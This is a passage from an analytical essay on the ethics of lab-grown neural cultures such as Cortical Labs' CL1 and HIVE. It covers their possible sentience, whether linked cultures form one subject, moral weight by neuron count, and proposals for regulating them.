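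The comparison is also weak evidence about whether a culture can feel. People who think a cockroach might be sentient think so because of its nervous system, its senses and how it responds to harm. Matching a cockroach's score at Pong would not give a culture any of these.

Besides the thermostat, *Neural Organoids* gives several examples of things that respond to their surroundings without feeling anything. Automatic windscreen wipers start when it rains. A smartphone can do far more than play Pong, yet few people think it feels anything. Bacteria are closer to the cultures because they are alive. *Escherichia coli* moves towards the chemical phenol and *Salmonella typhimurium* moves away from it, but we cannot conclude that phenol is pleasant for one and painful for the other.

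These examples show that approach and avoidance are not enough for sentience. They do not rule out feeling in a neural culture, which, unlike them, has neurons. But if the neurons are the reason for concern, playing Pong adds very little. A culture that has never been connected to a game would warrant almost as much concern, and scientists have grown such cultures for decades without much public concern.

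The philosopher Daniel Burkett compares DishBrain to a slot machine because it only takes in input and provides output. This comparison is inadequate because the same description fits a mouse's brain. If the mouse can suffer and the slot machine cannot, the difference must lie in what happens between input and output. Supporters of the structure view at least try to identify that difference, and a flat culture has none of the circuits they propose.

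### Does it matter that the cells are human?

The argument from the mouse would be the same if the devices contained mouse neurons, but many people find human neurons more troubling, perhaps because they think human cells might produce a human kind of experience. *Neural Organoids* rejects this inference because a "human organoid" is only an organoid made from human cells. It has no human body or nervous system around it, so any experience it had would probably be very unlike ours.

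DishBrain provides a little evidence on whether it matters if the neurons are human or mouse. The human cultures did somewhat better at Pong than the mouse cultures, but both learned in roughly the same way, and nothing about the human cultures' play suggested human thought. Human neurons might still turn out to support more complex activity than mouse neurons. On the structure view, this would matter because of what the cells can do, regardless of their species.

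Another possible reason is that human beings have a special moral status because of their species. But a culture, like donated blood, seems to be human tissue rather than a human being. If human cells were enough for this status, the kidney cells that served as a control in DishBrain would have it too. A defender of species-based status could say that only neurons count, but would then need to explain why, and the answer would probably involve thought or feeling.

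Lavazza and Massimini connect human origin with potential. They suggest that an entity with the potential for thought might aspire to be considered a person, and that researchers could not treat such an organoid merely as a commodity. *Neural Organoids* objects that they move too quickly from a glimpse of sensibility to the potential for thought. If that step were sound, we would also have to stop treating mammals as commodities. Some people would welcome this conclusion, but it does not depend on the cells being human. Unlike an embryo, a culture also has no natural course of development that would turn it into a person.

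The human origin of the cells affects public reaction. Kagan tells New Atlas that people feel unsure about the technology because it is biological, and especially because it uses human cells. *Brain Farming*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives devices like the CL1 little or no moral value but treats their use of human brain tissue as a political advantage, because it makes the danger of exploiting conscious systems easier for the public to grasp. Commenters disagreed about whether the tissue made sentience more likely. One thought a culture playing Pong was very unlikely to be more sentient than a modern language model, and another thought this far more likely than the reverse.

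Burkett argues that disgust at lab-grown brains would have a solid moral basis if they became truly sentient. But disgust is not evidence that they feel anything. It could also mislead people, because a company could avoid much of it by switching to mouse neurons without making its devices any less likely to suffer.

### Findings that would change the comparison

Adding nociceptors would remove one of the clearest differences between a culture and an animal. *Neural Organoids* considers this possible with an assembloid, a tissue made by joining several organoids. Pașca's group at Stanford took a large step in this direction in 2025, when it reported joining four organoids into a model of the pathway that carries signals from sensory neurons through the spinal cord and thalamus to the cortex. But a pathway can carry a signal about damage without causing pain, and *Neural Organoids* warns that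 connecting nociceptors to cortical tissue might not be enough to produce it.

A part that worked like a brainstem would matter more on Birch's proposal, particularly if it produced cycles of sleep and waking. The comparison would also be stronger if a device combined several senses, remembered harmful events and avoided them even when that meant giving up something it needed. These features would be most convincing together, in a system whose survival depended on its behavior.

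Measurements of neural activity might help too, but they are hard to interpret, as an earlier attempt shows. Some researchers had proposed criticality, a state on the boundary between order and chaos, as a marker of consciousness. Kagan says his team found it very clearly in cultures playing Pong. The team concluded that criticality is just what happens when a complex system is in a structured environment.

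Kagan's conclusion is more plausible, because models of sandpiles and forest fires can also reach a critical state, but someone who already thought the cultures were conscious could treat the same result as confirmation. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen note in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* that researchers validated the tests proposed for isolated tissue by comparing them with other signs of consciousness in humans and animals. The tests can't be checked this way in a culture, because there are no other signs to compare them with.

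Kagan and several ethicists have proposed working upwards instead, looking for morally relevant states in systems from single cells to whole brains, according to the University of Melbourne's *Cells in a dish can play games, but are they aware?* Kagan says in Sydney Opera House's *Why your next computer may be a lab-grown brain* that there is no evidence of consciousness in systems as simple as DishBrain, but that they could help explain how it arises in more complex ones. He works for the company that sells the devices, so independent researchers would need to check any finding that the devices feel nothing.

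Other results would weaken the comparison. If the cultures improved just as much when the pulses after a miss were equally strong but regular, it would be harder to argue that they avoid unpredictability. If researchers traced the improvement to small, uncoordinated changes at separate synapses, they would have less reason to think that anything in the dish evaluates the signal. Evidence that a fly's sentience depends on its central complex would also weaken the comparison.

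Tests on cultures could also change what we believe about animals. If a flat layer of neurons learned to trade off a harmful signal against a reward, it might deserve more concern. But the result could instead make trade-offs less convincing as evidence of suffering in any animal, as the worm's choices at the copper barrier could.

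## Whether linked cultures count as one subject

A single CL1 has far fewer neurons than a mouse, but Cortical Labs now installs the devices in racks. If all the cultures in a data centre formed one nervous system, it could have as many neurons as a mouse's without any individual culture being larger. If they do not, their combined neuron count is no more relevant to moral status than that of all the ants in a garden.

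### The data centres in Melbourne and Singapore

In March 2026 Cortical Labs opened a data centre in Melbourne with 120 CL1s. The company had been building up the racks since September 2025, according to Information Age, and researchers and developers use them over the internet. By August the site had around 20 paying customers, who rent a unit for US$2,200 a month, as The Straits Times' *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore's newest data centre needs to be fed* reports.

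A prototype at the National University of Singapore began operating on 16 July 2026 with a single rack of 20 units. The university's medical school supervises cell cultivation, and DayOne, a data centre operator, supplies the infrastructure. If regulators approve and tests of safety and energy use go well, the partners plan to expand to as many as 1,000 units. NUS Medicine (2026) describes the prototype as a validation phase before a move to one of DayOne's commercial data centres.

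Published neuron counts for the CL1 differ fourfold. The Straits Times gives at least 200,000 per unit, while IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for the Singapore rack, or 800,000 per unit. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), a technical paper on work done through the company's cloud service, also gives the higher figure. That figure matches the number of mouse cells in DishBrain, so it may have been carried over from that experiment, or it may include cells other than neurons.

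| Installation | Units | Neurons, at 200,000 per unit | Neurons, at 800,000 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE, a network of linked CL1s | 15 | 3 million | 12 million |
| Singapore prototype | 20 | 4 million | 16 million |
| Melbourne | 120 | 24 million | 96 million |
| Singapore, if the partners complete it | 1,000 | 200 million | 800 million |

Using the lower figure, as the rest of this section does, Melbourne has a third as many neurons as a mouse, and matching a mouse would take about 350 units. Using the higher figure, 89 units would be enough, and Melbourne already has more neurons than a mouse.

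But 25 honeybees in a jar also have 24 million neurons between them, and nobody thinks they form one large brain. The units in Melbourne interact even less than the bees do, since different customers use them for different experiments. Cultures can stay separate even when one team uses them together. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a server sent identical settings to several CL1s at once and combined their scores into a single result. This connected the cultures only as a drug trial connects its patients, by pooling their results.

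### HIVE

HIVE is a better candidate for a single system because its units work on the same problem at the same time. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes it as a network of 15 CL1s that divide tasks between them. Cortical Labs presented HIVE in late October 2026 at a conference on organoid intelligence in Washington.

Xataka's *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena* reports that combining seven units raised accuracy in a symbol recognition test from 80% to 99%. It also describes a test in which the cultures guided a character across a grid to a goal. The best single CL1 got 40% of the maximum score, several units that decided each move together got 70%, and specialised groups that divided up the task got almost 80%. A Deep Q-Network, the kind of learning program that Zhou and colleagues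 used for comparison, got 32%.

These results are preliminary, and the company has not published a formal study, according to the Russian news article *Учёные совершили прорыв в области создания объединенных в сеть компьютерных чипов*. The most important missing detail is how the units exchange information. One culture's firing might be used to stimulate another, or software might collect an answer from each culture and combine them. Both designs fit the description of units deciding together, but only the first connects the cultures to one another.

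The symbol test does not require any such connection. Suppose seven separate cultures are each right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and software picks the most common answer. The group would be right 97% of the time with two possible symbols, and more than 99% of the time with ten if mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. A simple vote could therefore explain the whole improvement.

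The specialised groups are more interesting, because a vote among identical units would not produce them. Xataka reports the company's claim that nobody programmed the division of tasks, and the Russian article even says that the units in effect "realised" they belonged to a larger network. But cultures can specialise without realising this, or representing one another at all. If one culture happens to respond more reliably to signals from the left, and the software relies on it more for left turns, a small initial difference can grow into a division of labour.

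### Sixty electrodes against billions of synapses

A mouse brain has about 71 million neurons joined by billions of synapses, and many of its pathways run in both directions. The neurons within a CL1 culture also form synapses with one another, but no nerve fibre connects one CL1 to another. A signal from one culture to another must leave through about 60 electrodes, pass through software and enter through about 60 more.

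The corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the human brain, has about 200 million fibres by the usual estimate, or one for every 80 neurons in the cortex. A CL1 has only one usable electrode for every 3,300 neurons. An electrode is also cruder than a fibre, because it picks up or stimulates whichever cells are near it.

Linking cultures through software does not in itself prevent them from forming one subject. If surgeons replaced every fibre of the corpus callosum with a tiny radio link that passed on each signal with the same timing, the patient would behave exactly as before, and many philosophers would say that the patient's experience would not change either. On that view, two cultures in different buildings could in principle form one subject if the links between them were rich enough. HIVE's links are very far from that, but nobody knows how rich they would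 have to be.

### Split brains and joined twins

Some evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy, whom surgeons treated by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In everyday life, each patient seems like one person. In the laboratory, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others flashed a word so that only the right half of the brain received it. The patient typically said they had seen nothing, because the left half usually controls speech, yet their left hand could pick out the object the word named. Many researchers concluded that the operation had produced two streams of consciousness.

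Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in 2017. They tested two patients who could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view. The patients could not, however, compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not. Critics reply that one half of the brain may have picked up hints from the other, for example through small movements. The operation also leaves the two halves connected through deeper structures.

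A small connection may be enough to keep the two halves of a brain working as one. Santander and colleagues reported in 2025 that a patient who had kept only about a centimetre of the corpus callosum showed almost normal coordination between the halves. This weakens the argument that HIVE's links are too thin for it to be one subject, although even that centimetre probably contained millions of fibres.

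Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue connecting their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees or feels. Yet each has her own preferences, and those who know them treat them as two people. Two brains can apparently share a lot of information without becoming one subject. This matters for HIVE because its cultures also grew separately, unlike the halves of a split brain, which began as parts of a whole.

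### Swarms and nations

A honeybee colony makes good decisions with much thinner connections. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites and return to dance for them, dancing more for better sites. Scouts also butt those advertising a rival site, which makes the butted bees stop dancing. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, the swarm moves there. The biologist Thomas Seeley has compared this to the way groups of neurons compete until one determines an animal's choice.

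Few people believe that a swarm of bees suffers in addition to its individual bees, even though a swarm of 10,000 makes collective decisions and has 9.6 billion neurons, about as many as 135 mice. If collective decisions and a high neuron count were enough to make a single subject, the swarm would have a stronger claim to be one than any planned data centre. Bees also divide their labour, so HIVE's division of labour is weak evidence that it is a single subject.

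Someone could reply that we underestimate swarms. Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if consciousness depends only on how physical parts interact, then the United States is probably conscious. Its people exchange enormous amounts of information, and as a group they respond flexibly to threats and opportunities. Most readers take this as a reason to look for a further condition on consciousness, and Schwitzgebel himself finds the conclusion strange.

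The philosopher Ned Block used a similar case in 1978 to attack functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role between inputs, outputs and other mental states. He imagined a billion people in China each doing the job of one neuron, exchanging signals by two-way radio and together controlling an artificial body for an hour. If functionalism is true and the people reproduce the workings of a brain, the nation has that brain's experiences. Block doubted that the nation would have any experiences.

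A functionalist can reply that our intuitions are unreliable here, because a brain also seems unlikely to have experiences when we think about single neurons exchanging chemicals. But even a functionalist need not think that HIVE is one subject. The people in Block's example reproduce every relevant connection in a working brain, whereas HIVE's designers chose its links to raise a score, without reproducing any particular connections in a brain.

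### The exclusion rule

Some theorists have tried to rule out minds made of other minds. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that nothing that can feel pain has parts that can feel pain separately, partly to exclude swarms of bees. Block objected that this is arbitrary, because if we discovered that tiny conscious aliens were operating the particles in our bodies, we would not conclude that we had never felt anything.

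Integrated information theory has a similar rule, called exclusion, but gives a reason for it. The theory uses phi to measure how much a system's parts add by acting together. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. This prevents a single neuron from belonging to both a culture's experience and a network's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of HIVE's 15 cultures has a phi of 5 and the whole network has a phi of 0.1. If no other grouping scores higher, each culture is a conscious subject and the network is not. If engineers strengthened the links until the network's phi reached 5.1, the network would be the only subject, and the experiences of the separate cultures would disappear. A tiny change in wiring, enough to move the network's phi from just below 5 to just above it, would replace 15 subjects with one.

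For existing devices, the theory suggests that linked cultures are separate subjects. If the cultures only send answers to a program that counts votes, no signals return and the phi of the whole is zero. Even if signals return, they pass through ordinary computer chips, which Tononi and other defenders of the theory argue have very little phi, whatever software they run. Under the theory, the cultures might therefore be separate subjects even if the software copied every signal perfectly. This conflicts with the radio-link example, where only the role of the signals mattered.

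### One hundred and twenty units against one human

Whether the cultures are separate can make a large difference to their moral weight. In the formula that sets moral weight by neuron count, the exponent a determines how quickly weight falls in smaller brains. For k units with N neurons each, the total is

separate subjects: k × (N / 86 billion)^a

one subject: (k × N / 86 billion)^a

The first total is k^(1 − a) times the second, so the two are equal if a is 1. The table gives the results in human equivalents, assuming the devices are sentient at all. It also shows whether any subject reaches a mouse-level threshold.

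| Units | a = 1, either way | a = 0.5, separate | a = 0.5, one subject | Mouse-level threshold, separate | Mouse-level threshold, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.000035 | 0.023 | 0.0059 | Below | Below |
| 120 | 0.00028 | 0.18 | 0.017 | Below | Below |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | 1.5 | 0.048 | Below | Above |

With an exponent of 0.5, the 120 units in Melbourne count for almost a fifth of a human if they are separate subjects, but for less than a fiftieth if they are one. Linking them into one subject would divide their combined weight by about eleven without harming any neurons. A defender of the square-root formula can explain this result, though it sounds absurd. Under the formula, doubling a brain's neurons less than doubles its capacity for suffering, whereas two separate beings can suffer twice as much as one.

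A threshold for moral status reverses the effect. At 200,000 neurons each, separate CL1s would not count, however many there were, but 1,000 of them would be a moral patient if they formed one subject. Disconnecting enough of the units would end that status. The neuron count is uncertain, and if each CL1 has 800,000 neurons, the existing 120 units would cross the threshold if they formed one subject.

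The number of subjects could also be between one and 1,000. If the Singapore site ran its units in linked groups of 15, as in HIVE, and each group were one subject, the total with an exponent of 0.5 would be about 0.39 of a human. Someone who wants to use neuron counts must first decide where each subject begins and ends, which requires a theory about how the neurons connect and cannot be worked out from the count.

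### The argument from scale

These totals are small, and they shrink further once we allow for the likelihood that the devices feel nothing. The argument from scale is that the total could still be large with enough devices. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a CL1 is sentient, and that a sentient one has a weight of 0.0015, which is what the formula gives with an exponent of 0.5. The expected weight of 1,000 separate units is then 0.0015 of a human, and that of a billion units is 1,500 humans.

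Nobody is close to building a billion, and Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) says the technology is years or decades away from challenging conventional chips. Al Bayan's *خلايا دماغية للإيجار*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, says the company has about 40 customers and some 4,000 people waiting for access. But at the price it gives, about $38,000 per unit, a million units would cost about $38 billion. By the same reasoning, animals matter far more for now. People kill 50 million farmed fish each year for every unit planned for Singapore, and the evidence that a fish can suffer is much better than the evidence that a unit can.

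The multiplication also leaves out how the risk is distributed, as it did in the shrimp example. The cultures are so similar that either nearly all are sentient or nearly none are, so using even a billion devices would most likely cause no harm.

Many people think such small chances should not dominate a decision. If they did, anyone could demand our attention by describing a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. One proposed solution is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men did not worry about it.

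The usual argument against ignoring small risks, that they add up, has little force for neural cultures because their risks are not independent. Someone who ignores 10,000 independent risks of one in 10,000 each has a 63% chance of suffering at least one of the disasters. But building a million more cultures would increase the possible harm without making it any more likely that cultures are sentient.

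A better reason for caution about the argument is that nobody knows the probability even roughly. One person may say one in 1,000 and another one in a billion, which changes the answer by a factor of a million, and no experiment has produced evidence that favours either. It is also unclear whether the experiences would be bad. If the cultures enjoyed predictable signals, more devices might mean more pleasure, and the argument would then be a reason to build them. The large number at the end of the calculation therefore comes mostly from the guess at the beginning, and better evidence about one culture would be more useful than a precise count of devices. This uncertainty does not justify treating the probability as zero.

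### Measurements that would bear on unity

Researchers could first compare HIVE with a simple vote among unconnected cultures. If the vote did equally well, there would be no reason to think the cultures were doing anything together. If HIVE did better, the researchers could replace the live signals from the other units with recordings from an earlier session. A drop in performance would show that the cultures depended on what the others were doing at that moment.

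Researchers could stimulate one culture and record the response in all 15, much as they measure the perturbational complexity index by stimulating one place on the human cortex and recording the response across it. It would be more plausible that the cultures form one subject if the effects spread to other cultures, changed their activity in different ways and then returned to influence the first. If the effects faded at the edge of each dish, the cultures would be more like separate systems than parts of one brain. Researchers would need to separate the cells' effects from the software's, since a program could easily spread one signal to every culture.

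In a further test, adapted from split-brain studies, researchers could send one pattern to one culture and a second to another, and reward the network for indicating whether the two matched. The software would have to pass signals between the cultures without comparing the patterns itself. Success would show that the network can combine information that no single culture received from outside, which the patients in Pinto's study could not do across the two halves of their vision. But a bee swarm can do something similar when it chooses between nest sites, even though most scouts have visited only one.

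## What protection a possibly sentient device should have

Nobody appears to have run these tests on HIVE, so companies, researchers and governments must decide how to treat neural cultures without knowing whether a rack of them contains one subject, many or none. Even if better evidence convinced people that a device could suffer, they might still disagree about whether anyone may sell it, experiment on it or switch it off.

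### Welfare protection and rights

Welfare protection limits how much people may harm a being, and usually lets them weigh the harm against benefits to others. A right is a claim that such benefits do not simply override. Suppose researchers could give 1,000 mice a painful disease to develop a drug that would save 10,000 people. If mice have only welfare protection, the researchers may go ahead once they have reduced the pain as far as they can and shown that the drug's benefits justify the remaining harm. But if mice have a right against such use, the researchers must not give them the disease, just as they must not give it to 1,000 unwilling people.

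In practice, laboratory mice have only welfare protection. In the EU and the UK, researchers need official approval to experiment on them and must relieve their pain where possible, but usually kill them when the experiment ends. Almost everyone accepts that mice are sentient, so most societies evidently do not think sentience alone gives a being a right to life.

In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu (2020) argue that absolute bans on harming or killing usually protect only persons, who have abilities such as rationality, autonomy or sophisticated self-awareness. A conscious organoid would probably have none of these, especially if it had never interacted with the world.

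A self-aware being, one that thinks of itself as having a future, can want things from that future, so even a painless death harms it. A being that only feels pleasure and pain has an obvious interest in avoiding pain, but its interest in living longer is more disputed. One argument for that interest is that death would deprive it of future pleasure.

CL1 cultures live for up to six months. If the cultures in a data centre were sentient and had only welfare protection, their owner could replace them whenever it was convenient, provided they did not suffer. If they had a right to life, the owner would need a much better reason to switch off their life support.

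Some philosophers think sentience supports rights. Gary Francione argues that every sentient being has a right not to be property, which would rule out selling a sentient CL1 however well its owner treated it. Tom Regan's 1983 case for animal rights relies on more than sentience. He argued that "subjects of a life", with desires, memory and a sense of their own future, have rights, and he gave mammals at least a year old as clear cases. A mouse might have rights by this standard, but a culture that could feel only brief discomfort would not clearly qualify.

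Another argument for giving organoids rights is that their cells are human. Lavazza and Reichlin, in *Human Brain Organoids*, contrast weighing harms and benefits with a principle that forbids using what is human merely as a means. They recommend that researchers not use organoids that have developed subjective experiences. They also suggest that a sentient organoid might rank above a mouse or a parrot, though probably below higher mammals. Its human origin seems to be the only possible reason to rank it above the mouse, since a mouse can do and feel a great deal that an organoid probably could not.

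### Kagan's comparison with animals

Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs thinks it very unlikely that the company's systems will become conscious. Even if they did, he says, people would still have to decide whether testing with them was wrong, because society already experiments on conscious animals and many people eat them with very little worry. In *Tech firms are making computer chips with human cells*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Sawai similarly ask whether using an organic computer for mental work would be any worse than using an ox to pull a cart.

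Existing practice may be wrong, however, in which case it cannot justify a new practice that resembles it. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, relies on the comparison with animal research and acknowledges this weakness. He thinks researchers should continue even if some of their organoids may become able to suffer, because the most realistic models are the most likely to lead to treatments for human diseases. But he admits that he is putting human welfare first and that the charge of speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species, is hard to refute. He also accepts that society's failure to agree on an alternative to animal research does not answer the objections to such research.

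Even someone who approves of animal research should hesitate to accept Kagan's comparison as a defence of the industry. People who defend experiments on mice usually do so on conditions such as independent review and a serious scientific purpose. If a sentient CL1 had the same moral status as a mouse, its users should have to meet similar conditions. Some companies currently require very little of their users. FinalSpark, for example, does not make customers who rent its organoids disclose how they intend to use them, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' report *Neural Organoids* (May 2026).

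McKeown's defence also would not justify many commercial uses. It depends on the hope of treating disease, and playing Doom does not treat disease. Many countries have laws against cruelty to oxen.

### What animal law covers

Animal welfare laws are the closest precedent for protecting a device. The table compares two British Acts, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, with the main European and American laws.

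| Law | What it regulates | Animals it covers | Some animals it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2010/63 | Scientific experiments | Vertebrates, including larvae that feed themselves and mammal fetuses in the last third of development; octopuses and their relatives | Crabs, insects |
| UK 1986 Act | Scientific experiments | Vertebrates other than humans, from similar stages of development; octopuses and their relatives | Crabs, insects |
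| UK 2022 Act | Government policy, through a committee that reports on its effects on animals | Vertebrates other than humans; octopuses, crabs and their relatives | Insects |
| US Animal Welfare Act | Research, sale, transport and exhibition | Dogs, cats, monkeys, hamsters, rabbits and other warm-blooded animals | Mice, rats and birds bred for research; all cold-blooded animals |

The EU directive applies to procedures that may cause an animal at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle. Before approving a project, officials must assess whether the expected results justify the harm. The directive also forbids severe pain that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, except in extraordinary cases. This limit works almost like a right, because ordinary benefits cannot override it.

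In 2002, the US Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act to explicitly exclude mice, rats and birds bred for research. Many of these animals still have some protection, because laboratories funded by the US Public Health Service must follow a separate policy that covers all live vertebrates.

None of the four laws mentions a neuron count, and neuron counts do not determine which animals they cover. The American Act covers a hamster, with about 90 million neurons, but excludes a laboratory rat, with about 200 million. European law covers a zebrafish larva once it can feed itself, when it has roughly 100,000 neurons, but not a honeybee, which has almost ten times as many. Evidence about behaviour and anatomy has had more influence. The British government added crabs and octopuses to the 2022 Act after the review by Birch and colleagues, which used the eight criteria.

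These laws do not cover neural cultures either, because a culture is not an animal. Ministers can extend both British Acts to more invertebrates without a new Act, but Parliament would have to change the law to cover a dish of human neurons. But an animal that carries a human organoid in its brain already has whatever protection the law gives its species.

British laws on human tissue leave the same gap. The Nuffield Council's *Neural Organoids* explains that the Human Tissue Act 2004 does not apply to material that researchers create outside the body. The law on human embryos stops applying once scientists have taken an embryo apart to make a line of stem cells. Local ethics committees, funders and tissue banks therefore make most decisions about neural organoids, with little shared guidance.

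The field's main international guidelines, from the International Society for Stem Cell Research, are voluntary. Koplin and Savulescu criticised the 2016 edition for recommending specialised review of embryos and embryo-like structures but not of brain organoids, which could become conscious without being able to develop into a person. In the 2021 edition, the society found no biological evidence that organoids of nervous tissue are conscious or perceive pain, so it did not recommend specialised review of them, but it told researchers to watch for ethical problems as they grow organoids for longer or join several together. The society updated the guidelines in 2025, mainly to change the rules for embryo models made from stem cells.

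### Five proposals

The proposals below run roughly from least to most strict. Most of their supporters have organoids in mind, so the last column involves some interpretation.

| Proposal | What would trigger protection | Effect on a CL1 today |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules yet | Reproducible evidence that several theories connect with sentience | None |
| Graded limits | Resemblance to the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks or later | Probably none |
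| Review of sentience candidates | A realistic possibility of sentience on at least one credible theory | Probably none |
| Treatment as if conscious | Uncertainty about whether the tissue is conscious | Limits on harm, if the rule applies to flat cultures |
| Moratorium on wide sale | Commercial use | An end to most sales and rentals |

Some bioethicists think that special precautions should wait for real evidence that organoids are sentient. They would look for signs that are important under more than one theory of consciousness, such as working circuits between the thalamus and the cortex. Their best argument is that unnecessary rules could delay treatments for people who are certainly suffering, to protect tissue that very probably feels nothing.

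The Nuffield Council's *Neural Organoids* similarly calls new legislation premature, but it recommends that institutions keep records of all their organoid research, because even they do not always know how much of it they are doing. It also calls on tissue banks, regulators, journal editors and funders to write guidance together. These steps address a problem with simply waiting for evidence, which may never appear if nobody is responsible for looking for it.

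Requiring several theories to agree is also ambiguous, because the result depends on how we count theories. An organoid with a working midbrain might count as conscious on several theories that focus on the midbrain and on none that focus on the cortex. We could treat this as agreement between several theories or as the opinion of one school. Birch avoids this problem by requiring only one credible theory, but he then has to accept more false alarms.

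Koplin and Savulescu propose matching the restrictions to an organoid's likely abilities. They cite estimates that human fetuses become conscious at around 25 weeks and begin to perceive pain at around 30. Because these estimates are uncertain, Koplin and Savulescu set the threshold at 20 weeks. An organoid less developed than a fetal brain at that stage would need no special rules.

Beyond that stage, researchers would have to show that the expected benefits outweighed the harm and that they could not use tissue without consciousness instead. They would have to use as few organoids as possible, choose ones with no more capacity to suffer than the experiment required, and minimize harm. Severe long-term suffering would be acceptable only for a critically important purpose. Koplin and Savulescu even suggest editing an organoid's genes so that it cannot feel pain. Researchers would also have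 to test for advanced abilities in organoids that might develop them, and perhaps give those organoids a richer environment or some form of company.

This approach restricts the riskier work without burdening the rest, but its main measure does not suit a biological computer. A flat culture has no equivalent fetal age, because it does not develop through the stages of a fetal brain. The order of the stages is also a problem, because Koplin and Savulescu associate the highest level of protection with organoids that interact with their environment, assuming these will be mature. A CL1 interacts with a simulated environment from the start, although it lacks most of the structure that would make consciousness plausible. Koplin and Savulescu would also like to use measures of brain activity, but nobody has validated one for a culture.

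Birch thinks governments should act when an organoid becomes a sentience candidate, for example by developing a working brainstem. He considers two responses. Governments could ban that type of organoid, for a fixed time or indefinitely, while still allowing simpler ones. Or they could license the research under a system modelled on the 1986 Act. Scientists would then have to convince a review board that the benefits justified the risk and that they could not answer the question with a simpler organoid.

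Birch's best argument for licensing is consistency. Scientists may already experiment on mice, which are clearly sentient, so it would be strange to forbid an experiment on an organoid that may not be sentient if it could replace one on mice. However, growing organoids often requires mice too. According to the Nuffield Council's report, many laboratories grow organoids in Matrigel, a substance from mouse tumours, and one mouse yields enough for 64 to 192 organoids. A thousand organoids would therefore require about 5 to 16 mice.

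A review board would have to weigh a harm that nobody can measure. Birch accepts that boards could make only broad judgements, because there is no agreed probability that any organoid is sentient. Boards would also have trouble recognising harm. In the article by Savulescu and colleagues, Kagan says that neurons in a dish cannot feel pain without pain receptors. But Birch cites phantom pain, which people feel in a limb they no longer have, as evidence that the brain's pain circuits can become active without a signal from the body.

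Even the effect of leaving a culture alone is unclear. Koplin and Savulescu suggest that a conscious organoid might suffer from a lack of sensation, and Kagan says that it is unnatural for neurons to receive no stimulation at all. If they are right, switching off the signals could harm a sentient culture, though it would be a relief if the signals were unpleasant. With a mouse, researchers have some idea of whether they are causing harm or relief, because the animal can move away or seek out a painkiller.

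Tsutomu Sawai and colleagues propose that, as long as we cannot tell whether human brain organoids are conscious, researchers should treat them as if they were. Takuya Niikawa and colleagues extend this to protecting organoids under animal welfare rules by default. The appeal is that protecting an organoid that feels nothing wastes only time and money, whereas if one can suffer and has no protection, researchers may hurt it repeatedly without noticing.

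The same reasoning could justify protecting almost anything somebody suspects is conscious. Researchers might also go back to using mice if organoids required the same paperwork and gave less useful results. The phrase "as if conscious" is also too vague to guide researchers, because consciousness does not imply any particular likes or dislikes, and a laboratory could follow the rule in good faith and still choose the wrong signals.

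McKeown describes another difficulty with avoiding all risk. Finding out when organoids begin to suffer might require creating some that do. Without such experiments, researchers would have to guess and might cause suffering by accident for much longer. He does not think deliberately looking for that point would solve the problem, because some useful disease models may need to experience stress. A computer company has no such need, so it would be easier to ask it to stay well away from designs that might suffer.

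One pseudonymous critic of Cortical Labs wants governments to consider a worldwide moratorium on the broad commercial sale of devices like the CL1, but leaves open whether the research should continue. The critic worries that living computers could follow the path of factory farming. Once companies depended on them, a firm that treated its cultures carefully might lose business to one that did not, and the industry would resist new rules. Such rules are easier to impose while a business has a few dozen customers than after it has millions. The critic adds that Cortical Labs' leaders have not promised to stop selling their devices if evidence of suffering emerges.

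But this critic also thinks that present devices have little or no moral value, so a moratorium would restrict them because of what later ones might become. A rule about sales would also be a poor way to prevent suffering, because a university could do worse things to a culture than a paying customer does, and many of Cortical Labs' paying customers are researchers anyway. A promise to stop selling a device if it meets agreed criteria would address the same concern while restricting much less, provided someone outside the company decided when the criteria were met.

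### A rule based on neuron count

None of these proposals uses a neuron count as its trigger, though the idea might tempt legislators. A law could, for example, require a licence for any device with at least a million living neurons. Companies know roughly how many cells they put on a chip, and inspectors could enforce the law without a theory of consciousness. Many countries already have a similarly simple limit, which forbids researchers to keep human embryos in culture for more than 14 days. That rule is useful partly because everyone can agree on how many days have passed.

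The million-neuron rule would be easy to evade. A company wanting a million neurons could put 200,000 on each of five chips and link them through software. Legislators could respond by adding up the neurons in linked devices, but they would have to define a link. If shared software counted as a link, the Melbourne data centre would need a licence for 24 million neurons, even though its units do unrelated work. If a link required the cultures to influence one another, inspectors would need to measure that influence, and the rule would be much less simple.

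Counting neurons can also be difficult. Published figures for the CL1 range from 200,000 to 800,000, so a limit of 500,000 could include or exempt the device depending on which figure is right. Cells also die during a culture's life, so a device might drop below the limit without anyone noticing.

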